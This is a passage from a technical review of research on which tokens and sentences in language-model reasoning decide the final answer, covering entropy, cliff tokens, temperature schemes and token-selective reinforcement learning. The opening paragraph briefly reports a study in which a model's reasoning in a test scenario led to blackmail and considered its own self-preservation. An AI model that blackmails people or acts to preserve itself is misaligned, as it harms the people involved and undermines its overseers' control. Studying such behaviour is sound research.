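With the earlier measure, all types of sentence had fairly similar effects. With the new one, planning sentences stood out, while self-preservation statements had a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, roughly enough to move a 50/50 outcome by two to four percentage points. Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements don't drive the blackmail, though they caution that the written reasoning may not match what happens inside the network.

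The result for planning is harder to interpret. If nearly every run that ends in blackmail includes a plan for it, keeping only the runs without such a plan will also remove most of the blackmail. Part of the large effect could come from this selection rather than from removing the original sentence.

Influence can also build up without any decisive sentence. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B exam questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. From 40 questions, they took reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question and gave the model increasingly long portions of this reasoning. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually. Some increase was inevitable because all the chosen reasoning ended in that answer, but it could have been sudden.

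Another experiment in the paper uses many base paths rather than a few. Qwen3-8B wrote 500 evaluations of each version of a job applicant's CV, and the researchers resampled once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences to estimate the average effect of an idea across runs. For instance, sentences that called the applicant overqualified made a rejection more likely. This design reveals more about the model's usual behaviour, but it can't show which sentence determined the outcome of a particular run.

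### Why sentences and tokens can give different results

The change in an answer's share over a sentence is the sum of the changes at its tokens. If ten tokens each raise the share by 3 points, the sentence raises it by 30, yet no single token would count as a fork. Changes can also cancel out. One token may lower the correct answer's share by 20 points and a correction later in the sentence may restore it, so the sentence appears to have no effect.

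Sometimes most of a sentence's effect comes from one word. The surname "Sara" is nearly certain after "Mia", so a token-level test shows the change in the answer coming from the first name, while a sentence-level test shows it coming from the full statement.

The experiments also differ in which alternatives they allow. Replacing a token in the middle of a sentence keeps the words before it, so the new version has to fit them. Resampling the whole sentence lets the model take a different approach from the first word. The filter in *Thought Anchors* excludes most alternatives that only change the wording, while Forking Paths Analysis tests every sufficiently probable token, including synonyms.

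The studies also differ in their models, temperatures, tasks and distance measures. Even *Forking Fast*, which tests both scales, uses one model for tokens and another for sentences, so its results don't show how much of the difference comes from scale alone.

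## Whether high entropy marks the tokens that matter

To test whether entropy identifies the tokens that matter, researchers need a separate measure of a token's importance. The most direct is the change in the probability of success when the token is added to the text. Three studies of this kind call the tokens they identify "pivotal", "critical" and "cliff" tokens, respectively. Unlikely draws cause far more of the drops in success probability than their frequency would suggest. The study of cliff tokens also reports large drops at near-certain tokens, which in theory shouldn't happen.

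### Pivotal tokens

In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) call a token pivotal if it sharply raises or lowers the chance of a correct answer. They used a recursive search to find such tokens for the training data of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model.

The search estimates the success probability at both ends of a solution by sampling completions from each point and checking their answers. If the two estimates differ by less than a chosen gap, it discards that segment. Otherwise it splits the segment in half and repeats the test on each part, until only single tokens remain. If one token in a 1,024-token solution causes the whole change in success probability, ten rounds of halving will find it.

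The search can miss tokens whose effects cancel out within a segment, so Abdin and colleagues guarantee that it finds every pivotal token only when the probability of success moves almost entirely in one direction. They used only questions that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy and very hard questions.

For one competition problem, 529 completions were run after every token of a GPT-4o solution at temperature 1. The model started with a 31% chance of success. Sampling the word "negative" raised that chance by at least 20 points, and sampling "(a" later lowered it by at least 20 points. A 20-point change is about six standard errors at this sample size, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

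Neither token was the most likely one. "Negative" had a probability of 31%, against 66% for "product", which gives an entropy of at least 0.7 nats. "(a" had 12% and "(b" had 88%, for an entropy of about 0.37 nats. Only the first would count as high-entropy under the threshold of 0.672 nats that Wang and colleagues use. An unlikely draw isn't always important, since many other tokens in the solution had a probability of 10% or less and changed little.

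A pivotal token often changes the chance of a correct answer without being a mistake. In one algebra problem, Phi-4 could multiply both sides by each denominator separately or cross-multiply at once. Both methods are valid, but the model reached the right answer more often when it cross-multiplied.

### Points of no return

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) looked for the token after which a wrong solution has almost no chance of recovering. They took 200 wrong solutions by the base version of Llama-3-8B, half to GSM8K problems and half to harder problems from the MATH dataset, and ran 64 rollouts after every token. The critical token is the first one after which no rollout succeeds and the success rate stays below 5% for the rest of the text. In one example, it is the word "owed", and using "paid" instead would have made a correct answer much more likely.

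They found a critical token in 199 of the 200 solutions. In the remaining one, they found a token that met only the first condition. But nearly every wrong solution must contain a critical token. Once the model has written a wrong final answer, its success rate is zero, so there must be a first point after which the rate stays close to zero. The definition doesn't require a large fall at that point, so the rate may already have fallen to 3% before the critical token takes it to zero.

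Ko and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B continue its wrong GSM1K solutions from just before the critical token, and 11.5% of the continuations were correct. When it continued from just before the first cliff token, 43.4% were correct. Both averages count a solution as zero if it has no such token. The model had usually lost most of its chance of success before it reached the critical token.

Lin and colleagues also forced the model to choose a different token at the critical position. About 30% of single attempts then succeeded, and for over 90% of the problems at least one of 64 attempts did. A success rate of only 4% per attempt would be enough to produce the second figure. Without forcing, the sampler could also choose the critical token again. If that token had a probability of 80%, the sampler would choose something else only a fifth of the time, so the chance of success before the draw would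 be 6% instead of 30%.

In 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH ones, the critical token was not the error that human readers had marked. In MATH, 56 came before the marked error and 31 after it. A model can apparently commit to a wrong answer before it writes anything false.

*Finding the Cracks* (2026), a later study, uses paraphrases to find candidate critical tokens. Replacing these tokens in wrong solutions raised accuracy much more than replacing random tokens did, so they matter more than arbitrary ones. But the comparison still doesn't measure how often the sampler would have picked other tokens instead.

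### Cliff tokens

Ko and colleagues measured the fall directly by running 64 rollouts from each position in the 1,610 solutions that their seven models wrote. They stopped early if no rollout had succeeded for 20 tokens in a row. The rollouts took 4,047 hours of A100 GPU time.

With $\hat p_{t-1}$ and $\hat p_t$ as the estimated success before and after a token, the token is a cliff if

$$\hat p_{t-1} - \hat p_t > 0.1 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{64} + \frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{64}}$$

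The square root is the standard error of the difference, so the threshold is higher where the estimates are noisier. It ranges from 18.0 to 24.1 percentage points. A fall from 18% to zero just meets the threshold, while a fall centred on 50% has to be about 24 points.

With a base threshold of 0.1, they found 709 cliffs in 358 of the 1,610 solutions. Raising the threshold to 0.2 leaves 202 cliffs, and raising it to 0.4 leaves 80.

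To test whether cliffs cause failures, Ko and colleagues took wrong solutions with at least one cliff and ran new rollouts from just before and just after the first one. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, 60% of the rollouts from before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23% of those from after it. The sampler could draw the cliff token again in the rollouts from before the cliff, so the 37-point gap is an estimate of how much the original draw lowered the chance of success. The gap is an average over only 21 solutions, though, and it was much smaller for some models. For Qwen3-4B on the same problems, the success rates were 38% and 36%, from four solutions.

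A cliff doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Of the 358 solutions with a cliff, 116 (32.4%) were correct. In one solution by Qwen3-4B, success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one cliff and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. The model then wrote "But wait" and began correcting its arithmetic, and success rose to 0.80. Neither cliff was at the arithmetic error.

### Three kinds of cliff

Ko and colleagues sort cliffs by whether the sampler took the greedy token and by the entropy at that position. A deterministic cliff is a greedy token at a near-certain position (entropy below 0.0561 nats). At higher-entropy positions, a cliff is uncertain if the token is greedy and sampled-off if it is not.

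| Model | Cliffs | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 47.9% | 34.4% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72 | 44.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 124 | 29.8% | 41.9% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 127 | 22.0% | 25.2% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | 16.8% | 25.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 111 | 9.0% | 28.8% | 62.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 84 | 45.2% | 29.8% | 21.4% |

Non-greedy tokens make up 2.5 to 4.8% of all the tokens these models generated, but their share of cliffs is about six times as high in Qwen3-8B and 17 times as high in Llama-3.2-1B. In Qwen3-8B, 17 cliffs were non-greedy tokens. When Ko and colleagues replaced each of these with the greedy token, success rose in 15 cases.

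For greedy tokens at less certain positions, the share of cliffs is only 0.9 to 1.5 times the share of all tokens, depending on the model. These positions are therefore not much riskier than average if the sampler takes the top token, and most of the extra risk comes from picking a different token.

### Can a near-certain token cause a cliff?

The table implies that 207 cliffs, or 29% of the total, are deterministic. But the chance of success before a draw is the average of the chances after each possible token, weighted by probability, so drawing a token with a probability of 99% can't lower it by more than one percentage point. In the three models for which Ko and colleagues report it, the average probability of deterministic cliff tokens was 99.9%, which limits the average fall to 0.1 points, while a fall must be at least 18 points to count as a cliff.

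The sampling settings sharpen the conflict. All seven models were sampled with a top-p of 0.95 or lower, so when a token has a probability of 99%, the sampler keeps only that token. Every rollout that starts just before it must begin with it. Rollouts from before and after the token therefore come from the same distribution, and the true fall is zero.

According to the paper's appendices, the original solutions and the rollouts used the same temperature, top-p and top-k. A mismatch in these settings could have broken this argument. On AIME, the length limit was 8,192 tokens for the originals and 4,096 for the rollouts, but this difference can't create a cliff because the rollouts on both sides of a token had the same limit.

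Six cliffs, three each in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, were non-greedy tokens at near-certain positions. Top-p should have removed those tokens before the draw, so the recorded probabilities must have differed at least slightly from the sampler's. Six cases are too few to account for the other 207 cliffs.

Chance is a better explanation. If the true success rate is 50% both before and after a token, two sets of 64 rollouts will differ by enough to count as a cliff about three times in 1,000. That is rare for one token, but every token was tested. At that success rate, about 69,000 near-certain tokens would produce 207 false cliffs, an average of 43 per solution. False cliffs are rarer when the success rate is close to zero or one, but long solutions give them more chances to appear, and solutions could be up to 1,024 tokens long on GSM1K and longer on the other two benchmarks.

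New rollouts can test this, because a real fall should reappear at about its original size, while a chance fluctuation should mostly vanish. The first column of figures below gives the average fall in the new rollouts across each model's solutions with a cliff, whether right or wrong. The last column shows how the non-greedy share changes if the deterministic cliffs and the six odd cases are left out.

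| Model | Average fall in new rollouts | Sampled-off, share of all cliffs | Sampled-off, share without deterministic cliffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 17.7% | 34% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 19.4% | 35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.15 | 28.2% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26 | 52.8% | 68% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.24 | 54.7% | 68% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.26 | 62.2% | 68% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.13 | 21.4% | 42% |

Every cliff showed a fall of at least 0.18 when the researchers first detected it. In the new rollouts, the average fall was well below 0.18 for the Qwen3 and Gemma models, but not for the Llama models. The Qwen3 and Gemma models also have the largest shares of deterministic cliffs. A software fault, such as treating partial text differently on the two sides of a token, would probably have reappeared in the new rollouts, so the shrinkage suggests noise.

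Another experiment by Ko and colleagues fits the same explanation. When they compared success at every fourth token instead of every token, they found only 40.7% of the cliffs. They suggest that success often recovers within a few tokens, but it would also appear to recover if it had never fallen.

### Do larger models fail more predictably?

In both the Qwen3 and Llama families, the share of deterministic cliffs rises with model size and the share of sampled-off cliffs falls. Ko and colleagues conclude that scaling up shifts errors from chance draws to deterministic ones. If the deterministic cliffs are false alarms, most of the evidence for that conclusion disappears. Among the remaining cliffs, the non-greedy share is 68% in all three Llama models. In the Qwen3 models it falls from 40% to 34% as size increases, but the largest model has only 50 such cliffs.

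Leaving out the deterministic cliffs still leaves false alarms among the other two kinds. If false alarms hit all tokens equally often, about 290 of the 709 cliffs are false, and sampled-off tokens account for 45 to 51% of the real ones in the Qwen3 models and 70 to 76% in the Llama models. With this correction, the share doesn't fall with model size in either family. The correction is rough because false alarms depend on the success probability, which may differ between kinds of token.

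Ko and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the text leading up to each of Qwen3-8B's 46 deterministic cliffs, and it had the same top token at 44 of them. When they tested Qwen3-8B on Qwen3-0.6B's cliffs, the top tokens matched at all 37. They interpret this as a bias shared by the model family. But near-certain tokens include word endings and repeated numbers, which models of any size predict easily, so ordinary tokens mistakenly flagged as cliffs would match too.

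They also trained three models to avoid cliff tokens. Training on uncertain cliffs raised Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K accuracy from 82.2% to 84.6%, while training on deterministic cliffs left it at 82.1%. They attribute this to the difficulty of shifting a probability of 99.9%, but there may also have been nothing to fix. The two smaller models gained about two points from training on deterministic cliffs, so the result isn't entirely clear.

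Larger models could still fail more predictably, but cliffs are a poor test of this. When the network itself makes an error nearly inevitable, the chance of success is low from the first token, so it can't drop sharply later. Ko and colleagues found no cliffs in 30 wrong AIME solutions by Llama-3.2-1B, where the chance of success never reached 5%. Running the same problem repeatedly would be a better test, since a predictable failure should occur in nearly every run.

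The recovery figures need similar caution because a solution with a false cliff had nothing to recover from. About 52% of Qwen3-8B's solutions with a cliff were correct, compared with 23% of Llama-3.2-1B's, but this difference may not mean that the larger model is better at correcting itself.

### Uncertain tokens that change nothing

Entropy is also high at some tokens that have no effect on the answer. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) give the example of a model choosing between "company" and "company's". The entropy is high, but the reasoning continues the same way after either.

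Pang and colleagues have models decide whether two numbers in a company's financial documents refer to the same fact. To filter out harmless choices, they take the five positions with the highest entropy in each greedy response and try three alternative tokens at each, running ten rollouts per alternative at temperature 0.7. A position counts as a fork if, for at least one alternative, more than half of the rollouts end in a different answer.

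One response forked in three places: between "transferred" and "financial", which fixed the meaning of the first number; between 2024 and 2023 for the second number; and between "different" and "consistent" in the verdict. The kind of fork depended on training. Models that had learned from human-written reasoning before reinforcement learning forked mostly at task-specific words, such as "different" and "annual", while models without that stage forked more at words such as "but" and "because".

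The filter skips low-entropy positions, so it misses any important tokens there. It also has a high false-positive rate on questions where the model's answers are split. If two answers are equally likely whichever token comes next, each alternative token has a 38% chance of passing the test, and at least one of the three will pass 76% of the time.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, report that entropy didn't predict a token's importance. They studied distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities on text that the student writes. For some tokens, which the researchers call "Rock Tokens", the student's probabilities still differ from the teacher's after training. Most are line breaks, mathematical symbols, digits and words such as "So" and "Wait".

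The researchers banned 200 candidate tokens, one at a time, throughout the student's output and measured the change in accuracy. On MATH-500, seven bans caused a statistically significant drop of at least one percentage point. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, three did. No ban significantly raised accuracy. The correlation between a ban's effect and the student's or teacher's entropy stayed between -0.07 and 0.07.

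This is weaker evidence than it appears. With 200 candidates and a 5% significance level, about ten would pass on each benchmark by chance, and none passes after correction for the number of tests. Jiang and colleagues instead rely on all ten significant effects being negative, which would be unlikely if their signs were independent coin flips. But all the bans on a benchmark are compared with the same baseline score, so an unusually high baseline would make all the measured effects more negative. And if most of those effects are noise, nothing could predict them, including entropy.

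Banning a word everywhere is also a different experiment from changing one draw. A model that can't write "So" can write "Thus", and entropy varies from one use of a word to the next. The result shows that a word's average entropy poorly predicts whether a model needs that word, but it is weak evidence about individual draws.

### How good a guide entropy is

Entropy carries some information about where an answer could still change. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) took responses by two Qwen3 base models to 20 maths problems each and resampled from 32-token stretches with high or low average entropy. It matched the stretches by position, because restarting earlier leaves more room for change. Resampling from high-entropy stretches was more likely to turn a correct response wrong, or a wrong one correct, than resampling from low-entropy ones. This is expected if the draws in high-entropy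 stretches have more influence, although 20 problems per model is a small sample.

*ARES* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, found that the entropy of single tokens mostly reflected choices of punctuation and function words. Words like "but" and "however" could have very low entropy even at a major turn in the argument. Average entropy over a short window was better than single-token entropy at detecting tokens that mattered to the reasoning, but windows of 16 to 32 tokens diluted the signal.

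Other measures can identify important tokens better than entropy, but they require a second, better-trained model for comparison. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaced some of a base model's tokens with those preferred by a version trained with reinforcement learning. Choosing the positions by how much the two models' probabilities differed improved the base model's reasoning more than choosing them by its entropy. Entropy favoured words such as "thus", while the better measures picked out more mathematical tokens.

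Few high-entropy tokens are cliffs. In Llama-3.1-8B, positions above 0.0561 nats produced a third of all tokens and 78% of the cliffs, but only 0.43 cliffs per solution. Even if the average solution were just 200 tokens long, fewer than one in 100 tokens at these positions would be a cliff. A higher threshold would exclude some of the tokens that aren't cliffs, but it would also lose tokens like GPT-4o's "(a" at 0.37 nats.

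Very low entropy is a more reliable sign, because drawing a near-certain token can hardly change the outcome. On average, entropy tends to overstate how much a draw matters, but it can understate the draw's importance when the sampler picks an unlikely token. The probability of the chosen token is then a better guide.

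## Experiments that act only on high-entropy tokens

Researchers have also intervened only at uncertain positions. They have sampled at those positions with a separate temperature, trained models only on them, and restarted answers from them. These experiments show that uncertain positions matter as a group, but not which individual draws change an answer.

### Separate temperatures

Wang and colleagues used two temperatures while Qwen3-8B solved AIME problems, and chose between them at each position by its entropy:

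$$T'_t = \begin{cases} T_{\text{high}} & \text{if } H_t > 0.672 \\ T_{\text{low}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers set separate temperatures for high-entropy and low-entropy positions, holding one at 1 while varying the other. Lowering the temperature at high-entropy positions reduced the average score much more than lowering it at low-entropy positions. Raising it moderately at high-entropy positions improved the score, while raising it at low-entropy positions could make the model write nonsense.

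If every option at the uncertain positions led to success equally often, changing the temperature there couldn't change the score, so at least some of those draws affect the answer. The drop in score also means that the model's most probable tokens were, on balance, worse choices than random draws from its own distribution. A few decisive tokens could explain this, but the model may also get stuck in a loop and never finish if it keeps choosing the most probable connective.

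Cooling the confident positions has little effect partly because the sampler already picks the top token there nearly every time. Heating them can have a larger effect because small chances add up. At temperature 1.5, an option with a 0.1% chance rises to 1%, so over 8,000 such positions in a long answer, the sampler would pick the unlikely option about 80 times instead of 8. The options at confident positions can therefore matter a great deal for the answer, even though the sampler seldom picks the bad ones.

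A later paper, *ReSET* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found nearly the reverse pattern in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model compressed to four-bit numbers to make it faster. It treated tokens with entropy above about 0.6 nats, again the top 20%, as uncertain. Lowering the temperature at confident positions consistently improved accuracy on AIME problems, while changing it at uncertain positions helped little beyond a moderate increase.

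Compression had made small mistakes more likely. In one example, "three" was still the most probable token, but "four" had become probable enough for the sampler to draw it occasionally, and when it did, the rest of the solution went wrong. Wang and colleagues used an uncompressed model and started from temperature 1, while the usual setting for the models in the later study was 0.6. Either difference could change which positions benefit from a lower temperature.

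Lee and colleagues also found that a fixed threshold misclassifies some tokens. Average entropy was 0.3 nats in one step of a solution and 0.9 in another, and digits in the higher-entropy step could exceed the threshold even though only one value was correct. So they compared each token's entropy with the average for its step, lowering the sampling temperature for tokens below the average and raising it for the rest. This raised the compressed models' accuracy by up to 2.6 points on a set of AIME problems.

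Raising the temperature at every uncertain position can also do harm. *Control the Temperature* (2025) examined the positions of whole numbers in solutions to school arithmetic problems. Sampling at some of these positions tended to produce a wrong answer, and the risk was higher where entropy was higher. The analysis covered only problems that greedy decoding had solved, so sampling could only lower accuracy. The result therefore doesn't show whether sampling helps or hurts overall.

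### Training on a fifth of the tokens

Wang and colleagues then asked whether reinforcement learning needs the confident tokens at all. Once a program has checked the model's attempts at a problem, each attempt gets a score relative to the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts are correct, those two score 1.73 and the other six score −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the network to make every token in a correct attempt more likely and every token in a wrong one less likely. Because the program checks only the answer, every token in an attempt gets the same credit, whether it is an equals sign or part of the idea that solved the problem.

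The researchers kept this procedure but updated the network using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The model still wrote complete solutions. Its probabilities at the other positions could change too, because the same weights produce every token.

They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 maths problems with the DAPO algorithm. The table compares updates from all tokens with updates from only the 20% with the highest entropy. Each score is the average accuracy over 16 answers per question, and the last column covers six maths benchmarks.

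| Base model | AIME 2024, all → top 20% | AIME 2025, all → top 20% | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.83% → 63.54% (+7.71) | 45.63% → 56.67% (+11.04) | +4.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.21% → 50.42% (+5.21) | 38.13% → 42.92% (+4.79) | +2.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.33% → 34.58% (+1.25) | 25.42% → 26.25% (+0.83) | +0.53 |

The gains were large for the two bigger models and negligible for the smallest. Since each year's AIME has 30 problems, a gain of 11.04 points means solving about 3.3 more problems. The 32-billion-parameter model also did better on programming problems, although its training data were mostly mathematics.

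Training the 8-billion-parameter model only on the other 80% of tokens made it substantially worse than training on all of them. The exact cutoff mattered less. The smallest model did about equally well with 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, while the larger two did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%.

Models trained on the top 20% also wrote longer answers. Average length rose by 24% for the largest model, 61% for the middle one and 37% for the smallest. Longer reasoning may account for some of the improvement, but the smallest model barely improved despite its longer answers.

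### Where training changes the model

The results don't show that the top 20% of tokens determine the answers. A 7,000-token solution has about 1,400 of these tokens, and the experiment can't distinguish those that affect the answer from those that only change the wording.

The confident tokens would teach the model little even if they mattered. When the algorithm raises the probability $p$ of the token drawn, the effect of that token's own logit is

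$$\frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial z} = 1-p$$

The size of the training update from a drawn token depends on one minus the token's probability, which is 0.4 for a token with a probability of 60% and 0.001 for one with 99.9%. Leaving out a position where one token is nearly certain therefore usually removes only a small update. Occasionally, though, the sampler draws a low-probability token at such a position, and the update is large. A rule based only on entropy discards most of these rare slips along with the routine tokens around them.

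Measurements of trained models fit this account. *What Broke & Why* compared a base model with its reinforcement-trained version at 2,048 positions in mathematical text. The higher-entropy half of these positions accounted for 99.8% of the change in predictions, and the 10% with the highest entropy accounted for 70.3%.

Training also mostly preserved which positions had the highest entropy. Wang and colleagues had the final 14-billion-parameter model write solutions, then computed the entropy of every position under both that model and the original base model. Of the positions in the top 20% for one, 86.67% were also in the top 20% for the other. Chance would give an overlap of 20%. But the comparison uses only ranks, so it would give 100% even if training had halved the entropy everywhere. It also doesn't show whether the model now favours different tokens at those positions.

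Training can also change confident predictions. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. Predictions barely changed at more than 83% of positions in the version trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% in the one trained with stricter limits. The largest changes under DAPO included some at positions where the base model had been confident, while those under the stricter method were mainly at positions where it had been uncertain.

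The team then swapped tokens between the models. Inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions gradually recovered the gains from training. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions reduced performance to the base level. A few token choices therefore account for much of the difference between the two models. This is stronger evidence of those tokens' influence than the training experiment, but it doesn't show how much two samples from the same model would differ by chance.

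### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have reproduced the gain only in part. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B with the top-20% rule and with several alternatives. The test closest to the original comparison was against Clip-Higher, a core part of DAPO that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the larger model scored 51.49% with the top-20% rule and 51.48% with Clip-Higher, while the smaller model scored 55.88% and 56.16%.

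The rule did better against GRPO, the algorithm DAPO builds on. It led by 4.2 and 4.8 points when training made eight updates from each batch of attempts, but by only 2.2 and 0.1 points with a single update per batch. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping training stable, which other methods can also do.

The length limit could explain some of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues capped solutions at 8,192 tokens during training, while Wang and colleagues allowed 20,480. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the 14-billion-parameter model trained on high-entropy tokens wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME answer, so a lower cap may have removed much of its advantage.

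Training on fewer tokens might also help whichever ones are chosen. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this by selecting the same share of tokens at random. Over three runs with text-only models, selection by entropy consistently beat random selection, especially when the share was small. With models that reason about images, selection by entropy did about as well as random selection and generally failed to beat training on all tokens. Entropy seems to help identify useful tokens for training in text, but this advantage doesn't reliably extend to other kinds of model.

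### Rival ways to choose tokens

Some newer methods select tokens by something other than entropy. Huang and colleagues focus on unlikely tokens that appeared in failed attempts, such as "wait" or "perhaps". Their method makes training less likely to eliminate these words, but it treats the least likely tokens as noise and ignores them. It reached 60.17% with Qwen3-14B, compared with 57.51% for the top-20% rule. When they gave the same protection to the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy, performance didn't improve.

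*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead uses the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. Entropy can be the same whether there is one clear favourite and a long tail of unlikely tokens or a close choice between two, but the gap is larger when there is a clear favourite. A gap of 0.9 or more gets a score of zero, and a gap of 0.3 or less, as in a 60/40 choice, gets the maximum score of one.

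*Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) combines the entropy with the probability of the token drawn, and *GMTS* (2026) drops tokens that would change the network only slightly. Both measures reflect a token's contribution to an update better than entropy alone does, but neither measures the token's effect on the answer.

*CreditFilter* separates a token's influence into two factors. The first, fork probability, is the chance that two independent draws at a position would give different tokens:

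$$C = 1 - \sum_v P(v)^2$$

The second, fork consequence, is how much such a difference matters for success. For a choice between two tokens, it equals $d^2/2$, where $d$ is the gap between their success probabilities. The product of the two quantities is the token's contribution to the variance of the outcome.

In the monarch example, the fork probability is only 0.095, but the consequence is 0.5, the highest possible. For an even choice between "The capital of Scotland is" and "It is", the fork probability is 0.5 and the consequence is zero. Entropy tracks fork probability but does not directly measure consequence. It would rank tokens well only if consequences were similar across positions, and the harmless choices of wording in earlier experiments suggest that they often differ.

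### Starting again from uncertain points

Entropy can also determine where to restart an answer. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, build on a method that repeatedly revises a draft. It cuts the draft at some point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps either the old or the new version using a rule that favours more probable texts. In the long run, each complete answer appears in proportion to its original probability raised to a power, usually 4. With that power, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

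Earlier versions of the method cut at a random position. If a model chooses its approach at token 30 of a 3,000-token proof, a random cut lands at or before that choice only 1% of the time. Zhou and colleagues therefore cut where entropy has just risen. With their settings, a position where entropy rises twice as much is 16 times as likely to be chosen.

They prove that this needs far fewer revisions in an idealised case where entropy rises only at real decisions. In actual text, entropy also rises elsewhere. They had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether each cutting point allowed a substantively different choice, without telling it how the point had been picked. Most of the entropy-based cuts did not, but they were about three times as likely to do so as random cuts (19.6% compared with 5.6% in mathematics, and 29.0% compared with 9.3% in programming).

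Zhou and colleagues also resampled the endings of mathematics solutions 16 times from each of several positions. The share of resamples with distinct final answers was 0.63 after large entropy jumps and 0.47 after small ones. The second figure is high because restarting at any position also redraws every later token. They chose the positions by entropy jump alone, so differences in how early the restarts occurred could explain part of the gap.

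Revising a draft takes many more tokens than writing one answer. To compare the methods at roughly equal token counts, Zhou and colleagues generated complete answers by ordinary sampling until they had used as many tokens as revision did, then kept the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. The low-temperature version used a temperature of 0.25 for mathematics and 0.2 for programming.

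| Model and benchmark | Repeated sampling | Repeated sampling, low temperature | Entropy-based cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 75.7% | 74.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 49.1% | 61.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2026 | 10.4% | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH500 | 78.2% | 74.4% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, HumanEval | 68.4% | 74.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2026 | 9.7% | 3.1% | 9.9% |

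Entropy-based cuts beat ordinary repeated sampling in all six cases, though neither AIME difference was statistically significant. They beat low-temperature repeated sampling in five. However, picking the most probable answer is a weak way to use repeated samples. In three of the six cases, it made low-temperature repeated sampling less accurate than a single low-temperature answer. Repeated sampling with a majority vote might have been a stronger baseline.

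The comparison with random cuts is more informative about entropy because everything else in the method stays the same. Entropy-based cuts scored higher on average in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, but by less than a point in half of them. Zhou and colleagues tested six of these combinations on paired runs and found a statistically significant advantage in two.

*Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method. The model writes up to 2,048 tokens by greedy decoding, then the method picks one position and samples 32 continuations from it. A majority vote decides the answer. Across three models and three benchmarks, this used 3% to 30% fewer tokens than 32 complete attempts. Accuracy rose in five of the nine cases, stayed the same in one and fell in three. The largest fall was from 66.9% to 62.1%, on graduate-level science questions. Sharing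 an opening saves tokens, but any mistake in the opening is carried into all 32 continuations.

The largest saving, 30% for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, must have come partly from shorter continuations. The model wrote about 21,000 tokens per attempt, so sharing an opening of at most 2,048 tokens would save less than 10%.

It is also doubtful that the method branches where the model is uncertain. Al-Khalili and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens and choose the position with the lowest average. The average is −2.3 if each of the ten has a probability of 10%, but −8.3 if one has 99.91% and the other nine have 0.01% each. The formula as printed therefore favours the most certain positions. The tokens the method picked most often included equals signs, operators and digits, which fits this reading.

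The choice of position may not have mattered much. A DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 86.0% whether the researchers chose the branching position by this rule, its reverse or the highest entropy. Branching at some later positions appeared to work better than branching early, but each position came from a different set of problems, so the problems for the later positions may have been easier.

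High entropy can also indicate a hard problem. *EAGer* (2025), which branches when entropy is high, reports a correlation of about −0.55 between a problem's peak entropy and Qwen3 4B's success rate on it. He et al. also found more very uncertain tokens in failed training attempts than in successful ones. A method that branches at uncertain tokens may therefore help by using more compute on hard problems, even if it doesn't branch at the right place within them.

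*FLEET* (Streltsov and Vitko, 2026) replaces random draws with a search. It records the tokens generated at uncertain points and each attempt's score, then steers later attempts away from choices that did badly. With Llama 3.2-3B and 32 attempts per task, it solved 66.2% of 222 easy programming tasks at least once, compared with 59.9% for ordinary sampling.

The comparison is uneven because the search learned from test results after each attempt and ordinary sampling did not. But the search did not need perfect feedback. When a separate reward model scored the attempts instead, it still found a correct program for 69.4% of the tasks. Some of the gain may come from not repeating the same choices. In these experiments, FLEET always took the highest-scoring token after its adjustments, so it produced different answers without any random draws.

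## Repeated runs of the same agent on the same task

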